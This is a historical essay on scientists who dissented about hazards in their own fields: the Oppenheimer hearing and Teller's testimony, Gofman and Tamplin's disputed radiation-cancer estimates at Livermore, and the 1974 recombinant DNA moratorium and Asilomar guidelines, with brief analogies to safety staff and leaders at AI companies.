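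The commissioners upheld the result on 29 June by four votes to one. According to Physics Today's *Decision* (1954), Strauss, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell signed the majority opinion, Thomas Murray concurred separately, and the physicist Henry Smyth dissented. The majority relied on "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character and his continuing contact with Communists, including two meetings with Chevalier in Paris in December 1953 (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). They wrote that he had been entitled to his 1949 opinion on the hydrogen bomb, and that neither they nor the Gray board had attached importance to it.

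This description doesn't seem to fit the Gray board, whose third ground was Oppenheimer's conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The board could say that it objected to what he did after Truman's decision, not to his 1949 advice. But the physicists who read its findings pointed out that it had cleared him of the specific hydrogen bomb charges and then faulted him for a lack of enthusiasm. Strauss's wording was also tactical. According to the notes in Brotherhood of the Bomb, he deliberately left the hydrogen bomb out of the Commission's statement to avoid alienating other scientists.

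Oppenheimer admitted lying to a security officer during the war about an espionage attempt, and a reasonable official could have denied him clearance for that alone. Smyth (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, called the episode inexcusable, but noted that it was eleven years old, that nothing similar had followed, and that there was no sign Oppenheimer had ever revealed a secret. He found the rest of the evidence weak.

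Security officials had known about most of Oppenheimer's associations for years and had kept him on, which suggests that the case came up in 1953 because of his advice and the enemies he made by giving it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Eisenhower had issued a stricter security order that April and no board had previously heard sworn testimony on the old allegations. Probably the policy dispute led to the case and Oppenheimer's lie about the Chevalier incident made it winnable.

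Oppenheimer lost his security clearance and his influence on nuclear policy, but kept his job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Strauss tried to have him dismissed but lacked the votes. The physicist Robert Christy, a former student of Oppenheimer's who spent 1960–61 at the Institute, found Oppenheimer's life "more strained" and had the impression that the hearing had taken a lot out of him.

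### Teller's testimony

Teller told the board that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but that he found many of Oppenheimer's actions confusing and wanted the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more" (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). In *Edward Teller in the Public Arena*, Brown and May (2004) judged that the testimony probably did not affect the outcome. Brown and May had both directed the weapons laboratory that Teller helped to found, and had often opposed him in public disputes.

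Teller's colleagues might not have learned exactly what he said, because the board had assured witnesses that the Commission would not release anything about the proceedings. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) pointed this out when the Commission published the 992-page transcript in mid-June. When Teller visited Los Alamos that summer, he held out his hand to Robert Christy in public at lunchtime, and Christy would not take it (*Robert Christy's Interview*, 1983). The two families had shared a house in Chicago after the war. Christy called the refusal instinctive and unlike him, and said in 1983 that relations were still cool. Teller wrote to the physicist Maria Mayer that he had felt like Daniel in the lions' den, and that Rabi was the worst of the lions. In January 1955 he told a reporter that many friends had dropped him, and that this hurt badly because he was an immigrant whose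 whole social and professional life was among physicists. The reporter's notes, published after Teller's death in the Christian Science Monitor's *A long-ago moment with Edward Teller*, describe him as close to despair, with tears in his eyes.

In a 1996 recording for Web of Stories, Teller named Eugene Wigner and John von Neumann among the Hungarian friends who stood by him. Brown and May write that most university physicists never forgave him, while scientists in industry and government were more evenly divided.

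Teller's testimony wasn't the only reason other physicists shunned him. He had spent years criticising Los Alamos and had helped set up a rival laboratory. In an interview with J. Weekly, he blamed the loss of most of his physicist friends on his promotion of the hydrogen bomb and a strong defence. But Christy's account ties the refused handshake directly to the hearing, and the timing of Teller's letters fits this.

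Teller's explanation for his testimony changed over time. In 1996 he said he had gone to Washington meaning to support the clearance, until Robb showed him part of Oppenheimer's testimony about Chevalier. He also said the hydrogen bomb had not been on his mind, but his letters from 1954 suggest otherwise. In May, before he knew how colleagues would react, he wrote to Strauss that Oppenheimer's "continued interference was exceedingly harmful". In July he told Strauss he had made "a grave mistake" by implying that a man's opinion could make him a security risk.

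### What the shunning deterred

The anger of other physicists did not stop Teller from testifying. He said in 1955 that they had put heavy pressure on him to support Oppenheimer, although he seems not to have foreseen how long their anger would last. It may have deterred Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory. Lawrence was due to testify against Oppenheimer but withdrew shortly beforehand, citing illness. He knew that colleagues were angry, but he also had severe colitis, which contributed to his death four years later, so illness may be the whole explanation. No physicist of Oppenheimer's standing later faced a similar hearing, and there is little evidence whether Teller's treatment would have discouraged the next witness.

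It did bring Teller close to a partial retraction. In July 1954 he wanted to publish a statement explaining his testimony, but Strauss and Robb talked him out of it. Robb advised that Teller's friends would not need a statement and his enemies would twist it. By then Teller depended more on people like Strauss for support, and they wanted him to stand firm.

Physicists could end their friendships with Teller, but they could not take away his security clearance, his laboratory or his audience in Washington. He and Strauss had both pushed for the new weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, which opened in 1952. Teller remained a driving force there for decades and directed it from 1958 to 1960. With Strauss's backing, he helped to interest the Army in the laboratory's weapons. When Eisenhower's disarmament adviser set up a group in 1955 to study arms inspection, nine of its first twelve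 members came from Livermore. Teller later opposed nuclear test bans and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and he helped to persuade President Reagan to adopt the Strategic Defense Initiative.

### Whether the hearing silenced other scientists

Many scientists predicted in 1954 that the Oppenheimer case would make advisers timid. On 12 June, Hans Bethe, the president of the American Physical Society, released a statement from its council, which was reprinted in Physics Today. The council feared that advisers would be tempted to give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". Oppenheimer's lawyers asked how any scientist could risk advising a government that might later judge his enthusiasm for its programmes.

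Historians have often attributed scientists' political silence to Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing. In their biography *American Prometheus* (2005), Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin argue that scientists learned from the hearing that they could serve the state only as experts on narrow technical questions. There is some evidence of intimidation, since the FBI looked into prosecuting some of Oppenheimer's defenders, including the physicist Jerrold Zacharias, whom it accused of lying under oath. But Jessica Wang's *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) places the retreat from political activism earlier, in the loyalty investigations of the late 1940s. If Wang is right, some of the silence attributed to the hearing began before it.

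Scientists protested immediately. *Protest by U.S. Scientists* (Papers Past) reports that the Federation of American Scientists called the case a "black mark" on the government's security system. Most of the scientific staff at Los Alamos publicly supported Oppenheimer, even though they needed clearances themselves. The Physical Society was more careful and declined to judge whether he met the clearance rules. It drafted one statement in case the charges were dismissed and another in case he lost, according to *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security clearance review* (Physics Today).

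Oppenheimer's prominent defenders did not lose their place as advisers either. Rabi told the board that the proceeding was "most unfortunate", but on 29 May, two days after it voted, he answered a question from Strauss about whether the United States could detect secret hydrogen bomb tests. Bethe wrote publicly against the hydrogen bomb in 1950, and the Commission had copies of his *Scientific American* article burned. He later worked with Eisenhower on arms control, and *Lecture by Herbert F. York* (York, 2005) discusses their collaboration. Outside government, the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition in 1958 from more than 9,000 scientists in many countries calling for an end to nuclear tests. A Senate subcommittee later summoned him to explain how he had collected the names.

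Scientists' advice then contributed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Eisenhower had brought scientists into the White House after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and Bethe and others helped work out which tests the United States could detect from a distance. Teller testified against the treaty, but the Senate approved it 80 to 19. Public fear of radioactive fallout also contributed, as did the Cuban missile crisis, which had made the American and Soviet governments readier to negotiate. But the treaty would have struggled in the Senate without a credible case that the United States could catch cheating.

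This record rules out a general silence among senior physicists, but it fits a milder version of Bird and Sherwin's claim. Fermi and Rabi had called the hydrogen bomb evil in 1949, whereas an adviser could answer technical questions about detecting explosions without making that kind of judgment. The record also offers little evidence about younger scientists, who had less protection than Rabi or Bethe. Nobody seems to have polled weapons scientists privately after the hearing, as Daniels had done in Chicago in 1945, so there is no good measure of how many kept doubts to themselves.

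### Late rehabilitation

The Commission gave its Enrico Fermi Award to Teller in 1962 and to Oppenheimer in 1963. President Johnson presented Oppenheimer's award that December, and a photograph shows Teller congratulating Oppenheimer. The award did not restore Oppenheimer's clearance, which he still lacked when he died in 1967. In 2004 a Senate committee passed a resolution praising his loyal service, but *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* notes that it did not mention the hearing.

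In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the Commission's powers, vacated the 1954 decision. She found that the Commission had broken its own rules and treated Oppenheimer unfairly, but she did not re-examine the charges about Chevalier.

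## Gofman and Tamplin's radiation estimates, 1969–1975

In the autumn of 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who studied radiation hazards at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, said that the government's limit on public exposure was at least ten times too high. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) paid for their work and applied that limit to nuclear power plants, so they were criticising their own funder, as safety staff inside AI companies sometimes do now. Within three years both had lost their research groups. By then the AEC had proposed reactor emission limits stricter than those the two men had first asked for.

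### The Livermore programme

The AEC set up a biomedical programme at its Livermore laboratory in 1963, after Soviet and American atmospheric bomb tests had revived public fear of fallout. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), an official history of nuclear regulation, the agency wanted new data on how radioactivity spreads and harms people, and expected the programme to employ 300 to 400 people within five years.

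People involved remembered a more defensive motive. In the Department of Energy's *Oral History of Dr. John W. Gofman, M.D., Ph.D* (1995), Gofman recalled the laboratory's director, John Foster, saying that the commissioners were under attack over radioactive iodine in Utah's milk and wanted the bomb designers to have medical advice. In the department's *Oral History of Biochemist John Randolph Totter, Ph.D* (1995), Totter, who later ran the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, said his predecessor, Charles Dunham, had hoped that a biology group at Livermore would give him "some control over the iodine problem".

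Foster wanted Gofman to run the programme. Gofman was a chemist and physician known for his research on heart disease. His doctoral supervisor, Glenn Seaborg, was by then the AEC's chairman. Totter said that Dunham distrusted Gofman's judgement but felt he had to accept him. Gofman also distrusted the AEC, and Foster offered to get him a written guarantee that he could return to his professorship at Berkeley. Gofman recalled warning the commissioners that he would not keep quiet about health risks. By his account, Seaborg replied, "Jack, all we want is the truth."

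Within three months, by Gofman's account, Dunham asked him and five others to talk a staff member, Harold Knapp, out of publishing a paper. Knapp had calculated that some people in Utah received about a hundred times more radiation from iodine than the AEC had said anyone could. The six found the work sound, and Knapp published it. Totter agreed that Knapp's arithmetic was right, but said the measurements could not show how much of the fallout was iodine.

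### The dispute over infant deaths

In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout had caused about 400,000 infant deaths and two million fetal deaths in the United States. The AEC sent Sternglass's paper to Gofman, who gave it to his former student Tamplin, a biophysicist. Tamplin concluded that infant deaths depended mainly on living standards and antibiotics, and that fallout could account for at most 4,000 infant and 8,000 fetal deaths. *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* (Calabrese, 2023) describes this as cutting the infant figure about tenfold, but going from 400,000 to 4,000 is a hundredfold cut, which agrees with Walker.

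AEC staff liked the rebuttal but not the thousands of deaths that Gofman and Tamplin still estimated. By telephone in August 1969, Totter urged them to publish the rebuttal by itself and send their own estimates to a technical journal with expert referees. Gofman took this as a request for a "whitewash" and told Totter to go to hell. Totter thought Tamplin had ignored experiments on mice and dogs, and wrote to him that the estimates were "simply incorrect". Walker finds that Totter and his staff were also worried about alarming the public. Asking for peer review is normal, but Totter asked for it only for the part that embarrassed the AEC. The agency didn't block publication, and the article appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December.

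### The estimate of October 1969

By then both men had become interested in nuclear power through Dean Abrahamson, a professor in Minnesota who was challenging the AEC over a planned reactor at Monticello. On 29 October 1969 Gofman presented their paper on the public dose limit to a meeting of electrical engineers in San Francisco.

The limit allowed the population an average of 0.17 rads a year, on top of natural and medical radiation. A rad measures how much radiation the body absorbs, and natural background radiation is roughly 0.1 rads a year. The limit came from a National Academy of Sciences panel on genetic damage, which in 1956 recommended that people receive no more than 10 units from man-made sources over 30 years. The panel assumed that medicine already accounted for half of that, which left 5 units over 30 years, or about 0.17 a year. The panel did not estimate how many cancers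 this dose would cause.

Gofman and Tamplin did, in a few steps that Calabrese sets out:

1. A person who received 0.17 rads a year from birth to age 30 would absorb about 5 rads.
2. They assumed that each rad raises the cancer rate by 1 percent, so 5 rads would raise it by 5 percent.
3. About 280 in every 100,000 Americans developed cancer each year, and 5 percent of 280 is 14.
4. Fourteen extra cases per 100,000 people, among roughly 100 million Americans over 30, is 14,000 a year.
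5. They added 2,000 cases because young children are more sensitive to radiation, for a total of 16,000 cases of cancer and leukaemia a year.

Walker gives the total as 17,000. Gofman and Tamplin later doubled the assumed risk to 2 percent per rad, which raised their estimate to 32,000. Some accounts describe these figures as cases and others as deaths. A 10 percent rise in the roughly 320,000 American deaths from cancer and leukaemia each year would also add 32,000.

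The 1 percent estimate came from data on people who had received far higher doses, mainly Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs and British patients treated with X-rays for spinal arthritis. Gofman and Tamplin extrapolated from those doses down to zero using the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose and that no dose is completely safe. AEC staff replied that a small dose spread over years probably does less damage per rad than a large dose all at once.

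The AEC's main objection was that nobody expected the whole population to receive 0.17 rads a year. Under the linear model, the number of extra cases falls in proportion to the average dose:

| Average dose to the whole population (rads a year) | Extra cases a year at 1% per rad | Extra cases a year at 2% per rad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (the full limit) | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.017 (the limit they proposed) | 1,600 | 3,200 |
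| 0.0017 | 160 | 320 |
| 0.00017 | 16 | 32 |

Reactor limits applied at a plant's boundary, and most Americans lived nowhere near a plant. Victor Bond of Brookhaven National Laboratory said the estimate gave a "fictitious dose" to a "fictitious population". AEC commissioner Theos Thompson calculated that all the reactors then running, under construction or planned would together cause less than one extra case a year.

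Gofman answered that if nobody would ever receive the full dose, the AEC could cut the limit tenfold without giving anything up. He recalled officials then saying that they weren't sure the lower limit would leave enough of a cushion. His argument about what the rule allowed was good, but the figure of 16,000 cases was still not a forecast. The San Francisco paper acknowledged that the public had received nowhere near the limit, but Gofman was less careful later. In March 1970 he predicted that the AEC would soon relax its standards and that cancer would rise by 30 percent, although the agency had been trying to tighten those standards about a week earlier.

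### Censorship, staff cuts and lost funding

Tamplin was due to speak about nuclear power at a scientific meeting in Boston that December. Roger Batzel, an associate director of Livermore, heavily edited Tamplin's paper and objected especially to a passage calling for a halt to new reactors. In his Department of Energy interview, Gofman said that only "the prepositions and conjunctions" were left, and that Tamplin could give the original version only as a private citizen at his own expense. Gofman told the organiser that Livermore was a "scientific whorehouse". The laboratory then backed down, and Tamplin gave a forceful talk.

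Walker thinks Gofman exaggerated the editing, because the paper Tamplin delivered still made his earlier arguments, though this is weak evidence if the laboratory had already dropped its changes. Walker also notes that Tamplin did not mention the threat to withhold travel money when he spoke to a trade newsletter at the time, saying only that the laboratory wanted him to "cool it" or reword the paper. But Walker calls the censorship indefensible. The AEC's commissioners had considered requiring scientists to get approval for their public statements and had decided against it, so Batzel either did not know about their decision or ignored it.

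On 5 July 1970 the *Washington Post* reported that Livermore had transferred eleven of the twelve people on Tamplin's staff. Gofman later remembered the number as thirteen. He lost two of his own twelve staff, but did not consider that a reprisal because other groups had lost as many. The AEC and Livermore denied punishing anyone. They said that budgets had fallen everywhere, that seven of Tamplin's staff had moved by mutual agreement, and that the work of three others was a low priority. According to Gofman, the AEC's inspector general found no evidence of harassment.

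Walker nevertheless concludes that the cuts were retaliatory "in intent and effect". They hit Tamplin much harder than others, and the AEC's dissatisfaction with his work began only after he criticised nuclear power. His conclusion carries some weight because he was a historian at the AEC's successor agency and was scathing about how both dissenters behaved.

Totter's account also undermines the official denials. In his Department of Energy interview, he said he had told Batzel that he did not want Tamplin "doing any responsible work" and would like to see Gofman replaced. He could not dismiss them himself, because the University of California employed them, but "Batzel slowly got rid of both of them". Totter's stated reason was their poor judgement, and he may have believed this, since he thought Gofman had made exaggerated scientific claims before the dispute. But he still kept their pictures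 on his wall in 1995 as a reminder of whom not to trust.

Gofman lost his own funding in 1972. By his account, Batzel told him the AEC had asked Livermore a year earlier to withdraw the $250,000 a year for his research on chromosomes and cancer. The laboratory had refused, and the AEC was now threatening to take the same sum out of Livermore's budget, in which case 13 other people could lose their jobs. Gofman asked the National Cancer Institute for the money, and its director was optimistic. Some weeks later a more junior official wrote that the work was outside the institute's main interests. Gofman assumed someone had warned the director off, but he had no evidence. He closed the programme and went back to Berkeley.

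Seaborg argued in 1970 that firing Gofman and Tamplin would be counterproductive. Gofman said that when he asked Seaborg for a public apology in 1994, Seaborg told him that other commissioners had wanted to go further and that he had "opted for lesser sanctions".

### How other scientists reacted

Gofman kept his office open to colleagues every morning. While he and Tamplin were preparing testimony for Congress in the winter of 1969–70, he noticed that they had stopped coming. Two scientists, on separate evenings, put their heads round the door to say that they agreed with his calculations. When he asked them to help, both said in effect that he had nothing to worry about as a professor, but "If I help you, they'll slice my throat."

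This is the most direct evidence in the case that fear kept colleagues quiet, but Gofman was paraphrasing two unnamed people about 25 years later. The difference in job security was real, however. Gofman had a professorship to return to, and he kept his research money for about two years after Tamplin lost his staff.

Many other scientists thought the two men were wrong. Twenty-nine radiation experts sent Congress a petition defending the existing standards. Most worked at universities or national laboratories, and some may also have depended on AEC money. But the two men's critics included Charles Mays, a University of Utah physicist who had sharply criticised the AEC's statements on fallout. He told Gofman and Tamplin that their paper on his experiments with dogs contained 71 numerical mistakes and left out results that did not fit a straight line. Calabrese reports that Gofman disputed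 some of the smaller errors but did not answer the charge of leaving out data.

Gofman also gave people reasons to avoid him. He wrote to Mays, "I am really inclined to tell you how idiotic you truly must be", and accused the nuclear industry and the AEC of lying to the public. Michael May, who had succeeded Foster as Livermore's director, told him to stop sending "such libelous letters" or leave. Some colleagues probably kept their distance because they feared for their jobs, but others may have wanted to avoid getting similar letters.

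Gofman and Tamplin both kept speaking out despite the sanctions. They raised their cancer estimate and went from asking for a tenfold cut in the radiation limit to demanding a limit of zero.

### BEIR I and the reactor rules

Gofman and Tamplin found allies outside their profession. Senator Edmund Muskie heard their testimony in November 1969, and state officials in Minnesota and Vermont cited their work against the AEC. Chet Holifield, who chaired the congressional committee overseeing the agency, was hostile. Gofman recalled him saying of earlier critics, "We got them, and we'll get you." The two expected the committee to bring in experts against them, so they wrote 14 papers in about three weeks.

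In late January 1970 Robert Finch, the cabinet secretary who chaired the Federal Radiation Council, wrote to Muskie that Gofman and Tamplin had raised the question of whether the limits were still acceptable. He rejected some of their premises but promised a review, which the council asked the National Academy of Sciences to carry out. The academy's report, *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1972), is known as BEIR I after the committee on the biological effects of ionizing radiation that wrote it. Finch's letter is unusually good evidence that dissent caused an official action, because he named the dissenters and gave their question as his reason for the review.

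The committee called for standards based, as far as possible, on estimates of risk and on comparing the costs and benefits of the alternatives. Like Gofman and Tamplin, it estimated cancer deaths by extrapolating in a straight line from high doses. But according to the National Academies' *Radiation in Medicine* (1996), the committee did not settle whether the true relationship between dose and cancer risk is a straight line.

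The evidence that Gofman and Tamplin caused the tighter reactor rules is weaker. The AEC's regulatory staff had begun work on lower limits before the public controversy, and by early 1970 the staff wanted a larger cut than the two men did. Holifield's committee blocked the new numbers, so the AEC adopted only a general requirement, effective in January 1971, to keep emissions "as low as practicable". In June 1971 the AEC went ahead with numerical guidelines over the committee's objections. The guidelines said that someone living at a plant's boundary should receive no more than about 5 thousandths of a rad a year, one hundredth of the existing limit for an individual. They became final in 1975.

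An AEC official denied that the agency was responding to Gofman and Tamplin. Walker doubts that the agency would have defied Congress and much of the industry without the public pressure they had helped to create. But he points out that the AEC also feared the new Environmental Protection Agency would announce stricter limits first. Gofman was unimpressed because the old limit was still in force.

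BEIR I supported Gofman and Tamplin's method more than their numbers. The committee estimated that exposure at the full limit would cause roughly 3,000 to 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000, which is less than a fifth of Gofman and Tamplin's later figure of 32,000. Bond's upper bound for the same dose was 3,400 cases, and he thought the true number was probably far lower. The principle that no dose is completely safe was also less of a break with official policy than Gofman and Tamplin claimed. Walker says the existing rules did not assume a safe threshold, contrary to what Tamplin said.

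Calabrese credits them with much more influence than this. He argues that they led the government to adopt the linear no-threshold model for radiation and then for cancer-causing chemicals, and that they helped stop the spread of nuclear power. He opposes the model, arguing that leukaemia rates among the Japanese survivors fell slightly at low doses before rising at higher ones. Tracing the model back to two activists and their error-filled papers helps his case against it, so his judgement of their importance calls for some caution. But Walker, who does not share that aim, also connects Finch's review to their claims.

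The geneticist Joshua Lederberg called Gofman and Tamplin's cancer figures "highly implausible", but for genetic reasons he advised the AEC to keep each person's exposure below 0.01 rad a year. That was lower than the 0.017 rad they had originally asked for.

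## The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1973–1976

In July 1974 eleven leading American molecular biologists asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms and copying them inside bacteria. They feared the experiments might create dangerous microbes. Two of the eleven had invented the technique, others were already using it, and they wrote on behalf of the National Academy of Sciences. They were not punished as Gofman and Tamplin had been a few years earlier. Biologists who thought the group's precautions too weak suffered more, though mainly from hostility and lost influence rather than lost jobs.

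### From a telephone call to a public letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz wanted to know whether bacteria could reproduce the virus's DNA. The usual laboratory bacterium was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Mertz described the plan that June during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, a 31-year-old microbiologist named Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", because one of the viruses under study might cause cancer in people.

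Berg asked other scientists what they thought and gave up the experiment. Pollack had challenged a more senior scientist, but in private and before Berg had any results to defend. Pollack later became a professor at Columbia University.

Some scientists thought caution was the greater danger. At a meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Black's conclusion that "it behooves us to accept some risk".

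The question became more urgent that year, when Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed they could insert foreign DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy. Scientists at a summer conference were worried enough to ask the National Academy to look into it, and the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, published the request as a letter in *Science*. The Academy's president, Philip Handler, referred the problem to Berg. Meanwhile, other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had abandoned. Berg was "really shocked", according to Time's *Doomsday* (1977). In April 1974 Berg's committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and decided to ask for a temporary halt.

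### What biologists agreed to put off

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, if such strains did not already exist. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. Berg and colleagues said only that scientists should carefully weigh experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

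The eleven scientists who signed the letter were well protected from sanctions by their peers. They included Boyer and Cohen, as well as James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA. All eleven gave up the experiments they asked others to give up, so rivals could not easily accuse them of protecting a lead. The Academy had endorsed the letter, so signing it was hardly a break with the scientific establishment. Many scientists protested, but no one in the field had enough power over the signers to punish them. Leaders of AI companies who warn about their own technology have some of the same protection.

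The full deferral lasted about seven months, until the end of February 1975, and had no legal backing. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed". But Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), recalled in his memoir *The Strands of a Life* (1994) that scientists enthusiastically presented new recombinant DNA results at the 1975 meeting, and asked, "what moratorium?"

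Both accounts could be accurate. In an interview, Sinsheimer (1992) gave the example of David Hogness, who had signed the letter and was putting random pieces of fruit-fly DNA into bacteria. But the letter had not asked anyone to stop that work. Complying put competitors at little disadvantage because the halt was short, applied to everyone, and still allowed many of the experiments they most wanted to do. They also requested plasmids from one another, which probably made it harder to break the agreement secretly.

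### The agreement at Asilomar

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people attended by invitation. Most were American scientists, but *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) also lists 16 journalists, along with representatives of companies and government agencies. Lawyers told the scientists how they might be liable for an accident.

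Sinsheimer recalled that the scientists were much more interested in the new results than in the hazards. Some feared an epidemic, while others said a few deaths would cost only a few million dollars. They still disagreed sharply as the last day approached. Sinsheimer gave much of the credit for the eventual compromise to Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Britain, where a government working party had just reported on the same problem. Brenner promoted biological containment, which meant using bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory. This appealed to scientists who did not want to wait for expensive new facilities. They expected to have the weakened strains within a month or two, but the first took a year or more to develop and was hard to work with.

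On the last day the participants agreed to end the general halt and match the precautions to the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the levels:

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
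| Low | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria | DNA from animal viruses or mammals |
| High | Airlocks, showers, treatment of all waste | Giving antibiotic resistance to the most virulent human pathogens |
| Too high to proceed | No existing facility was adequate | Toxin genes, DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products |

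Scientists could therefore resume work on animal viruses under stricter conditions, but they still had to leave toxin genes alone.

The summary statement doesn't mention biological weapons or the genetic engineering of human beings. The organisers must have known about both subjects, since The Spectator (1973) had responded to the first public letter by pointing out how useful the technique would be for biological warfare, and Berg had corresponded with the bioethicist Leon Kass about the social consequences of genetics. There was a practical case for leaving them out, because 150 people could hardly have settled them in four days. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) also point out, in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, that a treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month later. But the choice also limited the meeting to questions on which molecular biologists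 could claim to be the experts. Even that claim was shaky, since Berg and colleagues admitted that the people who built these molecules did not usually study how bacteria survive outside the laboratory.

### The NIH guidelines

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, basing them largely on Asilomar. They combined four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, with biological containment. The evidence that the scientists caused this policy is stronger here than in any of the earlier cases, because Berg's committee had publicly asked the NIH for an advisory committee and guidelines, and the NIH provided both.

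The guidelines applied to scientists funded by the NIH, which could enforce them by withdrawing the money. Sinsheimer doubted that the NIH would take a stand against most of the scientists it served. As chairman of the editorial board of the Academy's journal, he required authors to state that they had followed the guidelines, and some other journals did the same.

Sinsheimer's main objection was that nobody knew how dangerous any of the experiments were. Biologists could rank them by risk, but the NIH still had to decide how much protection each one needed. It chose levels that let scientists use modest facilities for the work they most wanted to do. Sinsheimer wanted scientists to replace *E. coli* with a bacterium that lives only at very high temperatures, and to confine the riskier work to about ten secure laboratories. He argued that no one could recall an organism that had escaped and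 was reproducing, whereas a dangerous chemical would eventually disappear once people stopped making it.

### How biologists treated the critics

Sinsheimer wrote that he became "a target for enmity". He had regularly served on committees of the National Academy and the NIH, but neither invited him again, even though he had answered the Academy president's appeals for members to get more involved. When he spoke publicly, junior faculty often told him they agreed but feared reprisals from the senior colleagues who controlled money and promotion. The evidence for these remarks, as with the two scientists who confided in Gofman, is one man's later recollection of people he did not name.

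Committees may simply have stopped inviting Sinsheimer because they preferred active scientists, and he had left research in 1977 to become chancellor of the University of California, Santa Cruz. The break wasn't complete either, since in the 1980s he organised a meeting that helped to start the Human Genome Project. Norton Zinder, who had signed the 1974 letter and later headed the project's NIH advisory committee, remarked on the irony that such a critic had launched it.

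Sinsheimer thought his colleagues were angry because his warnings might lead Congress to pass a law, which would be much harder to change than an NIH committee's rules. They also worried that talk of distant dangers would make politicians less willing to fund research. So they had practical reasons to want him to be quiet, whether or not they also resented him as the moral-rebel theory predicts.

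Some of the criticism was fair argument. In December 1976 Berg (1976) criticised Sinsheimer for campaigning against the research while seeking money for a containment laboratory at Caltech where it could be done. Sinsheimer answered that a chairman had a duty to support colleagues who wanted to work within the guidelines, and no right to impose stricter ones on them. Others were simply surprised. A former member of Sinsheimer's laboratory, reviewing Sinsheimer's memoir for Caltech, remembered being puzzled by his caution because he had earlier been more hopeful about humanity taking charge of its own evolution.

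Erwin Chargaff went further than Sinsheimer. He had discovered that DNA's chemical building blocks include two pairs whose members occur in equal amounts, an important clue to its structure. In a 1976 letter to *Science*, he warned that genetic experiments were terrifyingly irreversible. According to forum (2015), he believed science had crossed a forbidden boundary twice, first by splitting the atom and then by working out the chemistry of heredity.

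Chargaff's career at Columbia University had ended in 1975, according to the interview *Der Mensch macht sich zum Maßschneider des Schicksals* (Chargaff, 1984), so the university had few ways left to penalize him. Other biologists could still dismiss his warning by pointing to his resentments. Even Sinsheimer, who shared some of his fears, called him "a very embittered person" who believed he should have shared Watson's Nobel Prize. Sinsheimer may have been right, but Chargaff's resentment had no bearing on whether the experiments were reversible.

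Watson was much ruder about the critics, calling them "kooks" and "incompetents", as Time reported in 1977. One of his targets was George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard who supported efforts to ban the research there and at MIT. By then Watson regretted signing the 1974 letter. He called the moratorium "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of", according to the history of science magazine Distillations. Berg did not express regret, but by 1977 the controversy took up so much of his time that he could hardly do research. The main burden the warning placed on its signers was years of argument with politicians, activists and reporters.

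### The dispute reaches Cambridge city council

Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of Vietnam War protests, thought the wrong people were making the decisions. Its Boston-area chapter was not represented at Asilomar, but sent the participants an open letter arguing that such choices "cannot be made without public participation". *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the group's members at MIT surveyed 150 technicians, students and others in 1976. They raised everyday problems, such as poor safety training and a lack of clean places to eat, which had more to do with laboratory workers than with a hypothetical epidemic.

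The group got its chance when Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Several Harvard biologists objected. Carroll Williams threatened to move offices if the laboratory was built, and Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors might become infected. Worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch Harvard's internal review. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had long enjoyed fighting the university, learned of the plan from a newspaper story in June 1976.

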